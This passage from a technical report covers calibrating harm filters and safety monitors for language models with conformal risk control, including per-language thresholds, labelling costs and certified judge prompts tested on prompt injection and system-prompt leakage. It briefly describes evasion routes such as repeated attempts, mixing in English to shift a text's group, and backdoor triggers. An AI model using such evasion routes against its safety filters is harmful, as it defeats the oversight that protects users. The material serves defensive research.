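An operator can compute this bound at every threshold and take the highest threshold at which it is at most α. This gives the same threshold as choosing r from the Beta distribution. Other bounds work for any loss between 0 and 1 but can need far more data. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed loss. Even with no misses, this bound needs 600 texts to fall below 5%, about ten times as many as Clopper–Pearson.

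The choice between the two guarantees depends partly on how long a threshold stays in service. If an operator recalibrates every week on fresh examples, good and bad calibration samples average out, and the guarantee in expectation describes what users will experience over a year. If the operator calibrates once and keeps the threshold all year, the miss rate users experience depends on a single calibration sample. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* recommends the high-probability version when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough calibration examples.

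### Testing many settings at once

An operator can safely try hundreds of thresholds on the same calibration set when controlling misses, despite the apparent risk of finding one that passes by luck. The miss rate can only rise as the threshold goes up, so the only possible mistake is setting it a little too high.

Other settings have no such order. Suppose an operator tests 50 differently worded instructions for a guard, each with a true miss rate of 8%, on 100 harmful texts against a 5% target. An instruction passes conformal risk control if it misses at most four texts, and each has a 9% chance of passing. If their errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one passes and the operator deploys a guard that misses 8% of harmful texts.

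Some losses create this problem even with an ordinary threshold. For example, the share of blocked texts that are harmless can rise or fall as the threshold falls, and so can any score that adds penalties for misses and over-blocking. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) show that with m candidate settings, the expected loss can exceed α by an amount of order √(log m / n). They also construct cases where the excess reaches that order, so a better proof could not improve the order of the bound. For 100 settings and a loss between 0 and 1, their bound on the excess is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.8 points with 10,000. To guarantee 5% this way, an operator with 10,000 examples would have to aim for 3.2%, and one with 1,000 examples could not do it.

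Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, finds that the overshoot depends on stability, meaning how much the loss changes if one calibration example is added or removed before the setting is chosen. For monotonic losses, which only fall as the filter gets stricter, the instability term is zero, which gives a second, shorter proof of the original guarantee. For other losses, the term can be small if the loss changes smoothly and crosses α steeply in only one place, but an operator has to assume or estimate this. A cruder fix from the original paper is to replace each loss with its worst value at any stricter setting. This restores the guarantee but is useful only if the loss was already nearly monotonic.

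*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) does not need the settings to have any order, because it treats the choice as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate setting, the operator assumes that the true loss exceeds α and computes a p-value, which bounds the chance of seeing results at least this good if the assumption were true. A small enough p-value certifies the setting. The operator corrects for the number of tests so that the chance of certifying even one setting whose true loss exceeds α is at most δ. The operator may then deploy any certified setting, including the one that blocks the smallest amount of harmless text on the same data.

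The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of settings. With 100 settings and 95% confidence, each setting has to pass at the 0.05% level, which raises the smallest sample for a 5% miss rate from 59 texts to 149. Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The operator lists the settings from most to least promising without looking at the calibration data, tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. For miss rates and thresholds, the natural order runs from the strictest threshold to the loosest, and the smallest sample is again 59 texts.

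### What to count as a loss

A yes-or-no loss counts a missed insult the same as missed instructions for poisoning someone. An operator can instead give each harmful text a severity weight, up to 1 for the most serious, and use that weight as the loss when the filter misses the text. The weighted loss still falls as the filter gets stricter, so the rule and its proof do not change.

The weights do not cap grave misses, though. Suppose 10% of harmful texts are grave and have weight 1, the rest have weight 0.1, and the target for the average weighted loss is 1%. A filter can meet the target by catching all the mild texts and missing 10% of the grave ones, or by catching all the grave texts and missing 11% of the mild ones. The weights only set how many mild misses count as much as one grave miss. An operator who wants a firm limit on grave misses has to set a separate bound for grave texts,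 which requires at least 19 grave examples for a 5% target.

Another option is to limit conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages the loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. For yes-or-no misses, this adds nothing to a limit on the miss rate. If a filter misses 1% of harmful texts, the worst 5% of cases consist of that 1% and 4% with no loss, so their average loss is 20%. Limiting that average to 20% is therefore the same as limiting the miss rate to 1%. The measure becomes useful when losses are graded, as with toxicity scores.

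Methods for average losses do not carry over directly, because a single very bad text can change which cases count as the worst 5%. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, use a formula that gets round this. For a tail share τ, the tail average is the smallest value, over all cut-offs c, of

c + (average amount by which losses exceed c) ÷ τ.

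For any fixed c this is an ordinary average, so their method can control it while learning the best c from the stream of texts. After T texts, the observed tail average exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an adversary chooses the texts. For comparable methods that control the average loss, the excess is at most a constant divided by T. Ignoring the constants, the excess after 10,000 texts is at most 1% for the tail and 0.01% for the average.

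The operator also has to decide what counts as one case. With a 5% miss rate per text, more than 5% of attackers can succeed, because each can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Gao makes the same point about false alarms. A harmless task with ten independent 5% chances of an alarm will set off at least one 40% of the time. An operator could calibrate on attackers instead of texts, using the lowest harm score among each attacker's attempts, but would then need 19 attackers instead of 19 texts. Attackers who change their wording when a filter blocks them would also write different texts at a different threshold, which undermines exchangeability.

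### Certified prompts for guards without scores

Work from 2026 applies these tools to language models, but only some of the methods bound misses. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* comes closest to a miss-rate guarantee for a harm filter. Its method chooses the prompt for a general-purpose model that answers only "block" or "allow", and guarantees with 90% confidence that the model with that prompt misses at most a share α of attacks.

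The simpler of its two procedures, CPS, writes 20 candidate prompts, computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each with a Bonferroni correction, and picks the certified prompt that lets through the largest share of harmless text. The other, CRISP, repeatedly rewrites prompts using earlier certification results. Repeated testing on the same examples would normally invalidate the bound, so CRISP limits how much each test reveals and tightens the confidence levels as the search continues.

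CPS found no certifiable prompt in four of twelve tests on prompt injection, attacks that try to override a model's instructions. Two of these failures came at a 10% target on a dataset with 149 attacks for certification. Under the Clopper–Pearson formula, a prompt could miss at most five of the 149 (3.4%) and still be certified, whereas a single prompt fixed in advance could have missed nine. The other two failures came on a dataset with 903 attacks, where sample size matters much less and the pool probably lacked a good enough prompt.

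CRISP certified a prompt in all twelve tests, and every measured miss rate stayed within its target. On the larger dataset, with the older model gpt-4o-mini as the guard, the starting prompt missed 60% of attacks and let 90% of harmless texts through. Under a 10% target, CRISP's prompt missed 2% of attacks but let only 58% of harmless texts through. Under a 20% target, it missed 11% of attacks and let 86% of harmless texts through. In a rerun on 50 random splits with a 20% target, CRISP certified a prompt in 49, and all 49 stayed below 20% on test data. Their average miss rate was only 9%, so the procedure was stricter than its guarantee required and probably blocked more harmless texts than necessary.

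Two of the tasks concern a model's responses rather than users' messages. With a 30% target, the certified prompts missed 8% and 21% of responses that leaked a confidential system prompt, and 15% and 22% of those that disclosed private data. A 30% target is loose for a safety filter. The guarantee also covers only one attempt at a time. In a separate test, attackers could try up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks. At most 7% of the attacks had a variant that got past CRISP's strictest prompt, compared with 80% for a prompt from an ordinary optimiser, but the guarantee doesn't cover this result.

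### Monitors that bound other quantities

Threshold monitors score a conversation or response as it unfolds and raise an alarm the first time the score crosses a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* sets the threshold in two ways, with conformal risk control and with a high-probability bound. On two datasets of harmful exchanges, both versions kept false alarms within the target, which limits over-blocking but not misses. The monitors caught nearly all unsafe responses when they used a scoring model trained for the task, but fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations in a red-teaming dataset when they used Llama Guard, Meta's general safety classifier.

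The same work also gives the version that bounds misses, but tests it only on wrong answers to mathematics problems. The miss rate stayed within its target, but false alarms were high when the target was strict. These experiments support the method in general, but they do not show how much harmless conversation a monitor would interrupt if an operator capped its miss rate on harm at 5%.

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, bound the risk of what a model writes rather than what a filter misses. Their system checks each claim as the model generates it and regenerates any claim that a guard flags. They compute a high-probability upper bound on the average risk and use learn-then-test to certify settings for a 10% target. On two sets of harmful requests with added jailbreak text, the risk stayed below 10% for every certified setting. Checking claim by claim took about 7 seconds per response,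 while generating ten full responses and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds and left a higher risk.

The weakness is that Kang and colleagues define risk as the probability of "unsafe" that the guard assigns. If the guard gives a harmful Swahili response a 2% chance of being unsafe, the response counts as 2% risky, regardless of how a Swahili speaker would judge it. The certificate shows that the system steers the model toward text the guard rates as safe. A bound on actual harm would need human labels for the calibration outputs, as a miss-rate bound does.

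Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, asks when such a certificate is possible at all. He studies models that extract names, answer questions or classify texts and may withhold an answer when unsure. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and at most a share α of the released ones may be, the model has to withhold at least

(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

of its answers. The reasoning is short. Even if every withheld answer is wrong, the released ones can contain errors only up to α, and the two parts have to add up to μ. A model with 24% errors and a 10% target must withhold at least 15.6%, however much calibration data there is.

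The formula also applies to a filter meant to limit the share of harmful texts among those that get through. In the invented service, 2% of texts are harmful. To reduce the share to 0.1% among texts that get through, any filter must block at least 1.9% of all texts. The invented filter reaches about 0.1% but blocks 4.8%, and most of the difference is harmless text that a better score would let through. A miss-rate target has no such minimum, since in principle a perfect filter could meet it without blocking any harmless text.

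Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 of them, a bound that accounts for the variance of the losses certified 72, and one based on sequential betting certified 80. A better bound helps, but most combinations failed with all three, largely because the models made too many errors.

Gao's study covers monitors for AI agents that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. One benchmark supplied only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. Even a 10% limit on false alarms requires 29 at 95% confidence, so Gao's procedure returned no threshold. On another benchmark, a monitor scored unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

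Having enough calibration data does not help if the data differ too much from the test cases. On that second benchmark, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases, which Gao attributes to a mismatch between calibration and test data. Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another in 16 pairings, all with error rates above the target, and the fixed threshold missed its target in 14.

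## Defining the groups and collecting harmful examples

To set a separate threshold for a group, an operator needs a rule for deciding which texts belong to the group and a sample of harmful texts from it. A mistake in either can make the guarantee apply to different texts from those the operator intended, or invalidate it.

### What makes a group usable

The operator has to fix the groups before looking at the calibration scores. Suppose the operator notices that most of the misses in the Swahili calibration set come from Mombasa and makes Mombasa a separate group. The remaining Swahili texts now include unusually few low scores, because most of them went to the new group, so their threshold will be too high. Splitting off Mombasa may still be worthwhile, but both new groups need fresh calibration examples. Aldirawi and Guo's proof also starts from a fixed rule for assigning texts to groups.

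Each text's group also has to be known when the text arrives, since it determines the threshold. Whether the text is harmful doesn't have to be known yet. Each group also needs enough harmful texts for calibration, at least 19 for a 5% target. The usual ways of defining groups compare as follows.

| Group | Available when the filter runs | Common errors | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Usually, from the text | Short or mixed texts, small languages | Mild, though language can hint at ethnic origin |
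| Inferred dialect | Only as a guess | Quotation, imitation, unusual spelling | Serious where dialect stands in for race |
| Region | From settings or network address | Travel, VPNs | Moderate |
| Age band | If the account has a birth date | False birth dates | Serious for children |
| Self-declared identity | For users who answer | Blank or false answers | Serious, needs consent |

Grouping users by dialect or identity raises a legal problem as well as a statistical one. EU data protection law bars companies from processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Guessing that somebody writes African American English comes close to guessing their race. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) recommends inferring a protected attribute only if the operator already holds it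 lawfully or keeps the inference inside an audit of its own system. It advises against using an inferred label to decide individual cases, as a filter would if it picked its threshold by guessed dialect.

An operator can limit the miss rate for each English dialect without having the filter identify dialects when it runs. Annotators label the dialect of each calibration text, the operator calculates the threshold each dialect needs, and the filter applies the lowest one to all English texts. This threshold satisfies every dialect's bound, but it blocks more harmless text in dialects that could have used a higher one.

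Asking users to state their identity avoids guessing it, but covers only the users who answer. A guarantee for women who state their gender does not apply to women who leave the question blank. Those women belong to a "not stated" group, which needs its own threshold.

### When the group label is a guess

Language is the easiest of these groups to detect, but detection is still poor for many languages. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell et al., 2026) tested eight language identification models on web text that native speakers had labelled in 109 language varieties. GlotLID, which covered the most varieties, had an average F1 score of 96.5 out of 100 on clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text, even counting only the languages it supports. General-purpose models did not solve the problem. On African languages, OpenAI's GPT-5, now an older model, scored 66.6, compared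 with 90.6 for GlotLID on the same mix of test sets.

Text in small languages can easily end up in the English group. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a simple tool to remove stray English lines from their data, they had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Shona and three other languages because the tool misclassified too many of their lines as English. In a filter, the same error would apply the English threshold to Nigerian Pidgin text.

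Some texts have no single correct language label. Annotators gave two different labels to 2,043 lines in the CommonLID data, including 1,218 labelled as two kinds of Arabic and 658 labelled as English and another language. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models gave unsafe answers more often to questions that switched between languages than to English ones. They also note that most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text.

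Operators can merge languages that a classifier cannot tell apart. In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) merged some clusters of similar language varieties and added a label for text that is only noise. They also found that combining several identification tools makes the labels more precise but leaves far more text in small languages unlabelled. Unlabelled text still needs a threshold, so an operator who combines tools has to calibrate one for an "unidentified" group as well.

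When a classifier assigns the groups, the guarantee covers the texts it labels as Swahili, which are not quite the same as the texts written in Swahili. The invented service has 1,900 harmful texts in English and 100 in Swahili. Suppose its classifier recognises 80 of the Swahili texts and labels the other 20 as English. A Swahili threshold with a 5% miss rate lets through 4 of the 80. The English threshold applies to the other 20. If it stays at the service's old level, at which the filter missed 43% of harmful Swahili texts, about 9 of the 20 get through. Swahili speakers then have a miss rate of about 13%. Both groups, as the classifier defines them, still meet the 5% target, because the English group has only about 66 misses among 1,920 texts, or 3.4%.

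If the running filter uses a classifier to identify each text's language, the calibration set has to use that classifier's labels too. If native speakers correct the calibration labels, each language group is defined differently in calibration and in deployment, so the calibration texts are not exchangeable with the texts being filtered.

Octadion and colleagues measured how much results worsen in image classification when groups are guessed rather than known. Their models return a set of possible answers for each image, and the target was for 90% of the sets in every group to include the right answer. With predicted groups, the rate for the worst-served group stayed within 2 percentage points of the rate with true groups in 30 of 34 combinations of image data, model and training method. The largest difference was 5.1 points. A more accurate group classifier did not always give a smaller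 difference. One of the most accurate, with an almost perfect ranking score of 0.999, had a case above 2 points, while the least accurate, at 0.945, had none. These results are encouraging, but each classifier only had to tell two values apart, such as a land or water background, which is much easier than separating a hundred languages.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) uses the probability that a text belongs to each group, instead of assigning each text to one group. It fits thresholds so that the error rate, weighted by these probabilities, is close to the target in every group. The proof assumes that the probabilities are correct, and it only keeps the error rate within a wide margin around the target, so the rate can exceed the target. For a group with 5% of the harmful texts and a 5% target, one term of the margin alone stays above 5 percentage points,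 at 95% confidence, until the calibration set has about 1.3 million harmful texts.

The method does much better in practice than this bound suggests. In a test on toxic comments, it came closest to the target across 16 groups once it had more than 500 calibration examples per group on average. With 250, separate thresholds for toxic and harmless comments did better. The test grouped comments by the identities they mention, such as a religion, so the results do not show how well the method protects the people who write the comments.

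Users can also change the group they are assigned to. A teenager can enter an earlier birth year, and an attacker can add English words to a Swahili threat until the classifier labels it English. Calibration texts collected before such tricks became common do not represent later texts. For texts that mix languages or whose group is uncertain, the operator can apply the lowest threshold among the plausible groups. This cannot raise any group's miss rate, but it blocks more harmless text from people who ordinarily mix languages.

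### What random labelling costs

Suppose 0.5% of the texts in a group are harmful and the operator wants a miss rate of at most 1%, which takes at least 99 harmful examples. Finding them in random traffic takes

99 ÷ 0.005 = 19,800

labels on average. Nearly half of all samples of this size will contain fewer than 99 harmful texts. For a 95% chance of finding enough, the operator should plan for about 23,200. At 30 seconds per text, 19,800 labels take 165 hours, and ten such languages take 1,650. If the bound has to hold with 95% confidence for the deployed threshold, each group needs 299 harmful examples, or about 59,800 labels.

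Collecting enough texts also takes longer for small groups because they send fewer each day. If speakers of a language send 500 texts a day, collecting 19,800 takes 40 days, even if annotators read every one.

The operator can keep drawing texts until the 99th harmful one, because this stopping rule doesn't depend on the scores. Stopping as soon as the threshold looks convenient would favour samples that look good by chance. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) offers a guarantee for operators who want to check the threshold while still collecting examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the thresholds its method produces as the calibration set grows keep the risk within the target.

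### Why blocked and reported texts hide misses

Many moderation teams already have plenty of labelled harmful text, because reviewers check what the filter blocks and what users report. But calibrating only on the blocked texts leaves out every harmful text that the filter missed.

In the invented service, the old threshold blocked 57 of the 100 harmful Swahili texts. If the operator calibrates on only those 57 with a 5% target, α(n + 1) is 2.9, so r is 2 and the new threshold is the second-lowest score among them. The filter would then miss 44 of the 100 texts, one more than before, although the calculated upper limit was 5%.

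User reports include only the misses that somebody saw and objected to. A user who asks a chatbot how to hurt someone and gets an answer has no reason to report it. To avoid relying on user reports, Pinterest's safety team samples from everything users view, as it explains in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026).

### Cheaper ways to find harmful texts

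A simple random sample of a group's recent traffic preserves exchangeability if future texts resemble recent ones. Cheaper alternatives either need a correction or lose the guarantee for real traffic.

Pinterest's system estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks a policy. It is more likely to sample content with many views or a high risk score, and it uses weights to correct for this. For example, a text with a 5% chance of selection counts as 20 texts. This design is less useful for estimating miss rates.

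Suppose a group writes 100,000 texts, of which 500 are harmful. The filter scores 2,000 texts above 0.5, including 400 of the harmful ones. The other 100 harmful texts are among the remaining 98,000. An operator who labels half of the high-scoring texts and 5% of the rest uses 5,900 labels and finds about 205 harmful texts. A simple random sample of that size would contain about 30. But only about 5 of the 205 score below 0.5, where a threshold of 0.5 would miss them. Compared with the simple random sample, this design roughly halves the standard error of the estimated number of harmful texts, from 89 to 47, but the standard error of the miss rate stays at about 7 percentage points. To measure misses, the operator should use more of the labels below the likely threshold, on the texts there that are most likely to be harmful.

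Without weights, this sample is not exchangeable with new texts, so calibrating on it would repeat, in a milder form, the mistake of using blocked texts. The operator could restore exchangeability by randomly discarding nine in ten of the high-scoring examples, but that would leave about 25 harmful texts, fewer than simple random sampling would have found for the same effort. Every text also needs some chance of selection, or annotators will never see the harmful texts that score lowest.

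Drawing extra texts from small languages doesn't bias the thresholds if each language has its own, because each threshold depends only on texts in that language. A single threshold for all languages would need weights that restore each language's true share. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a method for this, but leaves open how to handle errors in the group labels.

Translated examples and purpose-written test prompts save the most labelling, because the operator knows in advance which texts are meant to be harmful, but neither is exchangeable with real traffic. A threshold calibrated on English threats translated into Swahili bounds the miss rate only for such translations, and Swahili speakers may threaten people in other ways. Translated and purpose-written texts are still useful for comparing filters. They may also be the only option for harms too rare to appear in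 a sample, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, though the guarantee then covers only attacks like the ones the writers thought of.

Searching for texts with existing tools has a similar limit. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used three language identification models and an existing dataset to find web pages for their annotators, because a random sample would have contained almost no text in the smaller languages. They warn that this method finds only text the tools already recognise. If an operator collects Swahili examples this way, the calibration set will lack the Swahili texts that the classifier labels as English.

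### Whose definition of harm

A miss rate is the share of texts labelled harmful that the filter misses, so it depends on who labels them. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and others, which found that annotators with more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English. If such annotators label the calibration set for African American English, it will include harmless texts mislabelled as harmful and omit some real attacks.

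Wrong labels weaken the guarantee. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) studies what happens to the standard guarantee when the recorded labels don't always match the true ones. Even small error rates matter when harm is rare. Suppose a sample of 19,800 texts contains about 99 harmful ones. If annotators wrongly mark 0.5% of the harmless texts as harmful, they add about 99 false examples to the 99 real ones. With a 1% target miss rate, the threshold is the lowest score among all 198. If the false examples are typical harmless texts, that threshold blocks about 99% of the group's harmless text. Real mistakes probably involve texts that look more harmful than average, so the filter would block less harmless text than this.

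This error is easy to fix, because a second annotator only has to reread the 198 texts marked as harmful. Overlooked harm is much harder to find, since it is scattered among 19,600 texts marked as harmless. Annotators from outside a community may well miss the same veiled threats as filters with little training data in its language. The calibration set then leaves out the texts that the filter is most likely to miss, and the threshold ends up too high. Sabadin and colleagues point to AfriHate, a collection of hate-speech data in fifteen African languages. Its creators used native speakers familiar with the regional culture, which they consider necessary for meaningful measurement.

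Even native speakers will disagree about whether some texts are harmful, and the operator has to choose a rule for these before calibrating. Suppose three speakers of a dialect label a sample, and 120 texts get at least one vote for "harmful", including 80 that get two or more. A filter that misses 4 of the 80 and 20 of the other 40 has a miss rate of 5% under majority vote and 20% if one vote is enough. The operator therefore has to state the voting rule and who voted in any published guarantee.

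Pinterest uses a language model for most of its labelling and checks the results against examples with trusted labels. This greatly reduces the cost per label, but the operator needs such a check in every language. A model that performs poorly in Swahili could miss the same harmful texts as the filter, which would make the measured miss rate misleadingly low.

### Active labelling under a budget

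*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) presents a method that lets the operator decide whether to pay for a label as each text arrives, and names safety filters for language models as one use. Each text has a known probability q of being labeled, which can depend on the text but never falls below a fixed minimum. The method divides the loss on each labeled text by its q to make up for the texts that were not labeled.

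For each candidate threshold, the method starts with a virtual stake of 1 and bets repeatedly that the threshold is safe. After each text, it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(α − loss ÷ q),

where λ is the size of the bet and an unlabelled text has a loss of 0. If the threshold were unsafe, the stake would not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 1/δ would be at most δ. A stake of 20 therefore certifies the threshold with 95% confidence. The filter starts by blocking everything and moves to looser thresholds as the method certifies them. The guarantee holds at all times at once, so the operator can stop labelling whenever the threshold is good enough.

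The best probability of labelling a text is proportional to how uncertain its loss is, given the text. A text that scores above the candidate threshold cannot be a miss, so its label adds no information about the loss. Labels should therefore go to texts below the threshold that have a reasonable chance of being harmful. A model that predicts the loss can reduce the noise further, and bad predictions slow the method down without breaking the guarantee.

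Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with a 10% risk target and a budget of 30% of the labels. With the same number of labels, it reached less cautious settings than labelling every example or labelling a random 30%. It exceeded the risk target at some point in fewer than 5% of trials.

Active labelling saves fewer labels here because harmful text is much rarer than the errors in those tests. The method bounds the average loss over all texts, so in a group with 0.5% harmful texts, a 5% limit on the miss rate becomes a 0.025% limit on the average loss. If annotators label everything, the stake reaches 20 after about 12,000 texts without a miss. Random labelling takes a similar number, about 11,800, to find 59 harmful examples, the minimum for 95% confidence. If the labelling probability q can fall to 10%, a single miss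 can count tenfold, so the method must place smaller bets and needs about 120,000 texts. Annotators label at least 10% of these, again about 12,000. Active labelling can make better use of labels beyond this minimum, but it does not lower the minimum, and the extra texts it needs take longer to collect from a small group.

The method offers some savings, but it assumes that texts are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. It also needs a reliable estimate of the share of texts that are harmful, to convert a miss-rate target into the kind of target it uses.

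### Calibrating without harmful examples

Harmless examples are easy to find, but a threshold set on them alone controls only over-blocking. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a bound on over-blocking for such a threshold and notes that the bound does not limit how much unsafe text gets through.

In *OSCS*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Hu, Zhang and colleagues control what they call the false acceptance rate in a live stream without any known malicious examples. Their method estimates from the stream how likely an input with a given score is to be benign, and accepts or rejects each input as it arrives.

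The same researchers explain the idea in more detail for a fixed batch of inputs. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, estimate one score distribution from a clean calibration set and another from the unlabelled inputs, which mix clean and malicious ones. The probability that an input with score w is clean is

(share of clean inputs) × (density of clean scores at w) ÷ (density of all scores at w).

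The method then accepts inputs in order, starting with those most likely to be clean, and stops before the estimated share of malicious inputs among those accepted exceeds the target.

*SAFER* describes the false acceptance rate as the proportion of malicious inputs that pass as clean, which is the miss rate, but its formula divides by the number of accepted inputs and so gives the share of accepted inputs that are malicious. In a group where 0.5% of texts are harmful, a filter that blocks nothing has a miss rate of 100%, yet its false acceptance rate is 0.5%, well within a 5% target. Keeping the miss rate below 5% in this group would require a false acceptance target of about 0.025%. *OSCS* also estimates the chance that an input with a given score is malicious, so its guarantee probably concerns the same share.

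A target that small would be hard to certify this way. The proof for *SAFER* allows the true rate to exceed the target by a term that shrinks slowly as the amount of data grows. Even under the most favourable smoothness assumption, shrinking this term tenfold takes roughly 10,000 times as much data. The guarantee for *OSCS* also allows the rate to exceed the target, by an amount that vanishes over time.

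*SAFER* also assumes that malicious inputs never score like the most ordinary clean ones. This is plausible for backdoor attacks, in which a hidden trigger phrase makes a tampered model misbehave, because the trigger often leaves clear traces inside the model. The published code for *OSCS* runs such attacks in streams of 20,000 inputs on three datasets of news, reviews and social media posts, and the method was also tested on jailbreaks. The assumption is least plausible for languages the filter handles poorly. If harmful Swahili texts score like everyday conversation, the method will count them as clean, and only labels from people who read Swahili can reveal the mistake.

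## Setting a separate threshold for each group

Once an operator has fixed the groups and collected harmful examples from each, it can apply the single-population threshold rule to each group separately. This method, called Mondrian conformal risk control, is simple, but each threshold is based on only a fraction of the examples, so some groups may get a poor threshold or none at all.

### The procedure

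Mondrian methods divide examples into cells that don't overlap. A cell can depend on the input, its label or both, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in their textbook. For a filter that limits misses, the cells are "harmful and in Swahili", "harmful and in English" and so on. Harmless texts go in separate cells, and the operator sets no bound for those.

1. Fix the filter, the groups and a target α for each group before looking at any calibration scores.
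2. Take the harmful texts in the calibration set, sort them by group and count them. Group g has n_g.
3. For each group, round α(n_g + 1) down to a whole number, r.
4. If r is at least 1, use the r-th lowest harm score in the group as its threshold. If r is zero, block everything the group writes.
5. When a new text arrives, identify its group and block it if it scores at or above that group's threshold.

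An operator can set a different target miss rate for each group, such as 1% for teenagers and 5% for adults. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) points out that the groups cannot overlap, so Swahili-speaking teenagers need either a separate group or another method.

In the invented service, with its 2,000 harmful texts and a 5% target, the procedure gives these thresholds.

| | Harmful texts | Misses at the old shared threshold | New threshold | Misses at the new threshold |
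|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,900 | 57 (3%) | 95th-lowest score | 94 (4.9%) |
| Swahili | 100 | 43 (43%) | 5th-lowest score | 4 (4%) |

The total number of misses barely changes, from 100 to 98, but Swahili speakers no longer see such a large share of them. The English threshold goes up because the old one was stricter than a 5% target requires. The filter now wrongly blocks English text less often but lets slightly more harmful English text through. An operator who dislikes this tradeoff can keep the old English threshold without breaking the guarantee.

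### What Aldirawi and Guo prove

Aldirawi and Guo, whose November 2026 theorem keeps each group's expected loss within its target, call this control exact because it needs no large-sample approximation. They also limit how far the expected loss can fall below the target. If B is the largest possible loss, the expected loss in group g lies between

α − (B + J) ÷ (n_g + 1) and α,

where J is the largest total drop in the group's losses at any single threshold. (If n_g is itself random, as when an operator labels a fixed number of texts, the lower limit uses the average of the fraction over n_g.) For misses, B is 1 and J is at most the largest number of harmful texts that share a score.

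Tied scores weaken the theorem's lower limit on the expected miss rate. With 999 harmful texts, a 5% target and no ties, the expected miss rate is exactly 5%. If up to 10 texts can share a score, the theorem guarantees only that it is between 3.9% and 5%. If up to 50 can share one, as with coarse severity levels, the lower limit is below zero and therefore useless.

Aldirawi and Guo simulated three equally common groups with a target loss of 0.5. A single threshold gave an overall loss of 0.497, but the loss in the hardest group was 1.091. Separate thresholds brought the loss in every group close to 0.5.

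### Why exchangeability within a group is enough

The proof for a single population assumes that the calibration texts and the new text are exchangeable. With a separate threshold for each group, only the harmful texts within each group need to be exchangeable.

Suppose the whole sequence of texts is exchangeable, and the harmful Swahili texts are in positions 3, 17 and 40 and in the last position, which holds the new text. Swapping the texts in position 3 and the last position gives an equally likely sequence, with harmful Swahili texts still in the same four positions. The same is true of any reordering of these four texts, so given their positions, every order is equally likely. The earlier proof therefore applies to the harmful Swahili texts alone, with n_g in place of n.

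An operator can also assume less from the start. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) describes Mondrian models as requiring exchangeability only within each cell, which leaves the mix of cells free to change. Suppose the Swahili share of harmful texts doubles from 5% to 10%. At the old shared threshold, the overall miss rate rises to

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 43% = 7%,

so the average guarantee fails even though nobody has changed how they write. With separate thresholds, the expected miss rate is at most 5% in each language, so it is at most 5% overall for any mix. A surge in the number of attacks does no damage either, provided the new attacks resemble the old ones.

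Changes within a group do break the guarantee. If Swahili traffic doubles because the service has opened in another country, the new users may write differently from those in the calibration set, and the filter may then miss a larger share of harmful Swahili outputs than the guarantee allows.

### Too few examples in a group

The procedure blocks everything a group writes if n_g + 1 is below B/α. For misses with a 5% target, this means fewer than 19 harmful examples from the group. Aldirawi and Guo prove that, under fairly broad conditions, no other rule can avoid this. They call the limit a support barrier, because the group has too little data to support a guarantee.

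Suppose a group has 18 harmful calibration texts, all with the highest possible score. The filter would catch all of them at any threshold, so the calibration set shows no losses. Suppose also that some rule uses these results to set the threshold at 0.4.

A valid rule has to work for any exchangeable sequence, including 19 harmful texts that arrive in random order, 18 with the highest score and one with a score of 0.39. The low-scoring text has a 1 in 19 chance of arriving last. If it does, the calibration set consists of the 18 high-scoring texts, the rule sets the threshold at 0.4 and the filter misses the new text. The probability of a miss is therefore at least 1/19, or 5.3%, which exceeds the 5% target.

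The same argument applies to any threshold above zero, not just 0.4, because a text could score just below it. The only safe choice is therefore to block everything. With 19 calibration texts, the same argument gives a probability of 1/20, which is exactly 5%, and the contradiction disappears.

Aldirawi and Guo extend the result to calibration texts with any scores, not only the highest. The imagined text again scores just below the chosen threshold. This version requires a continuous range of thresholds and a rule that doesn't depend on the order of the calibration texts.

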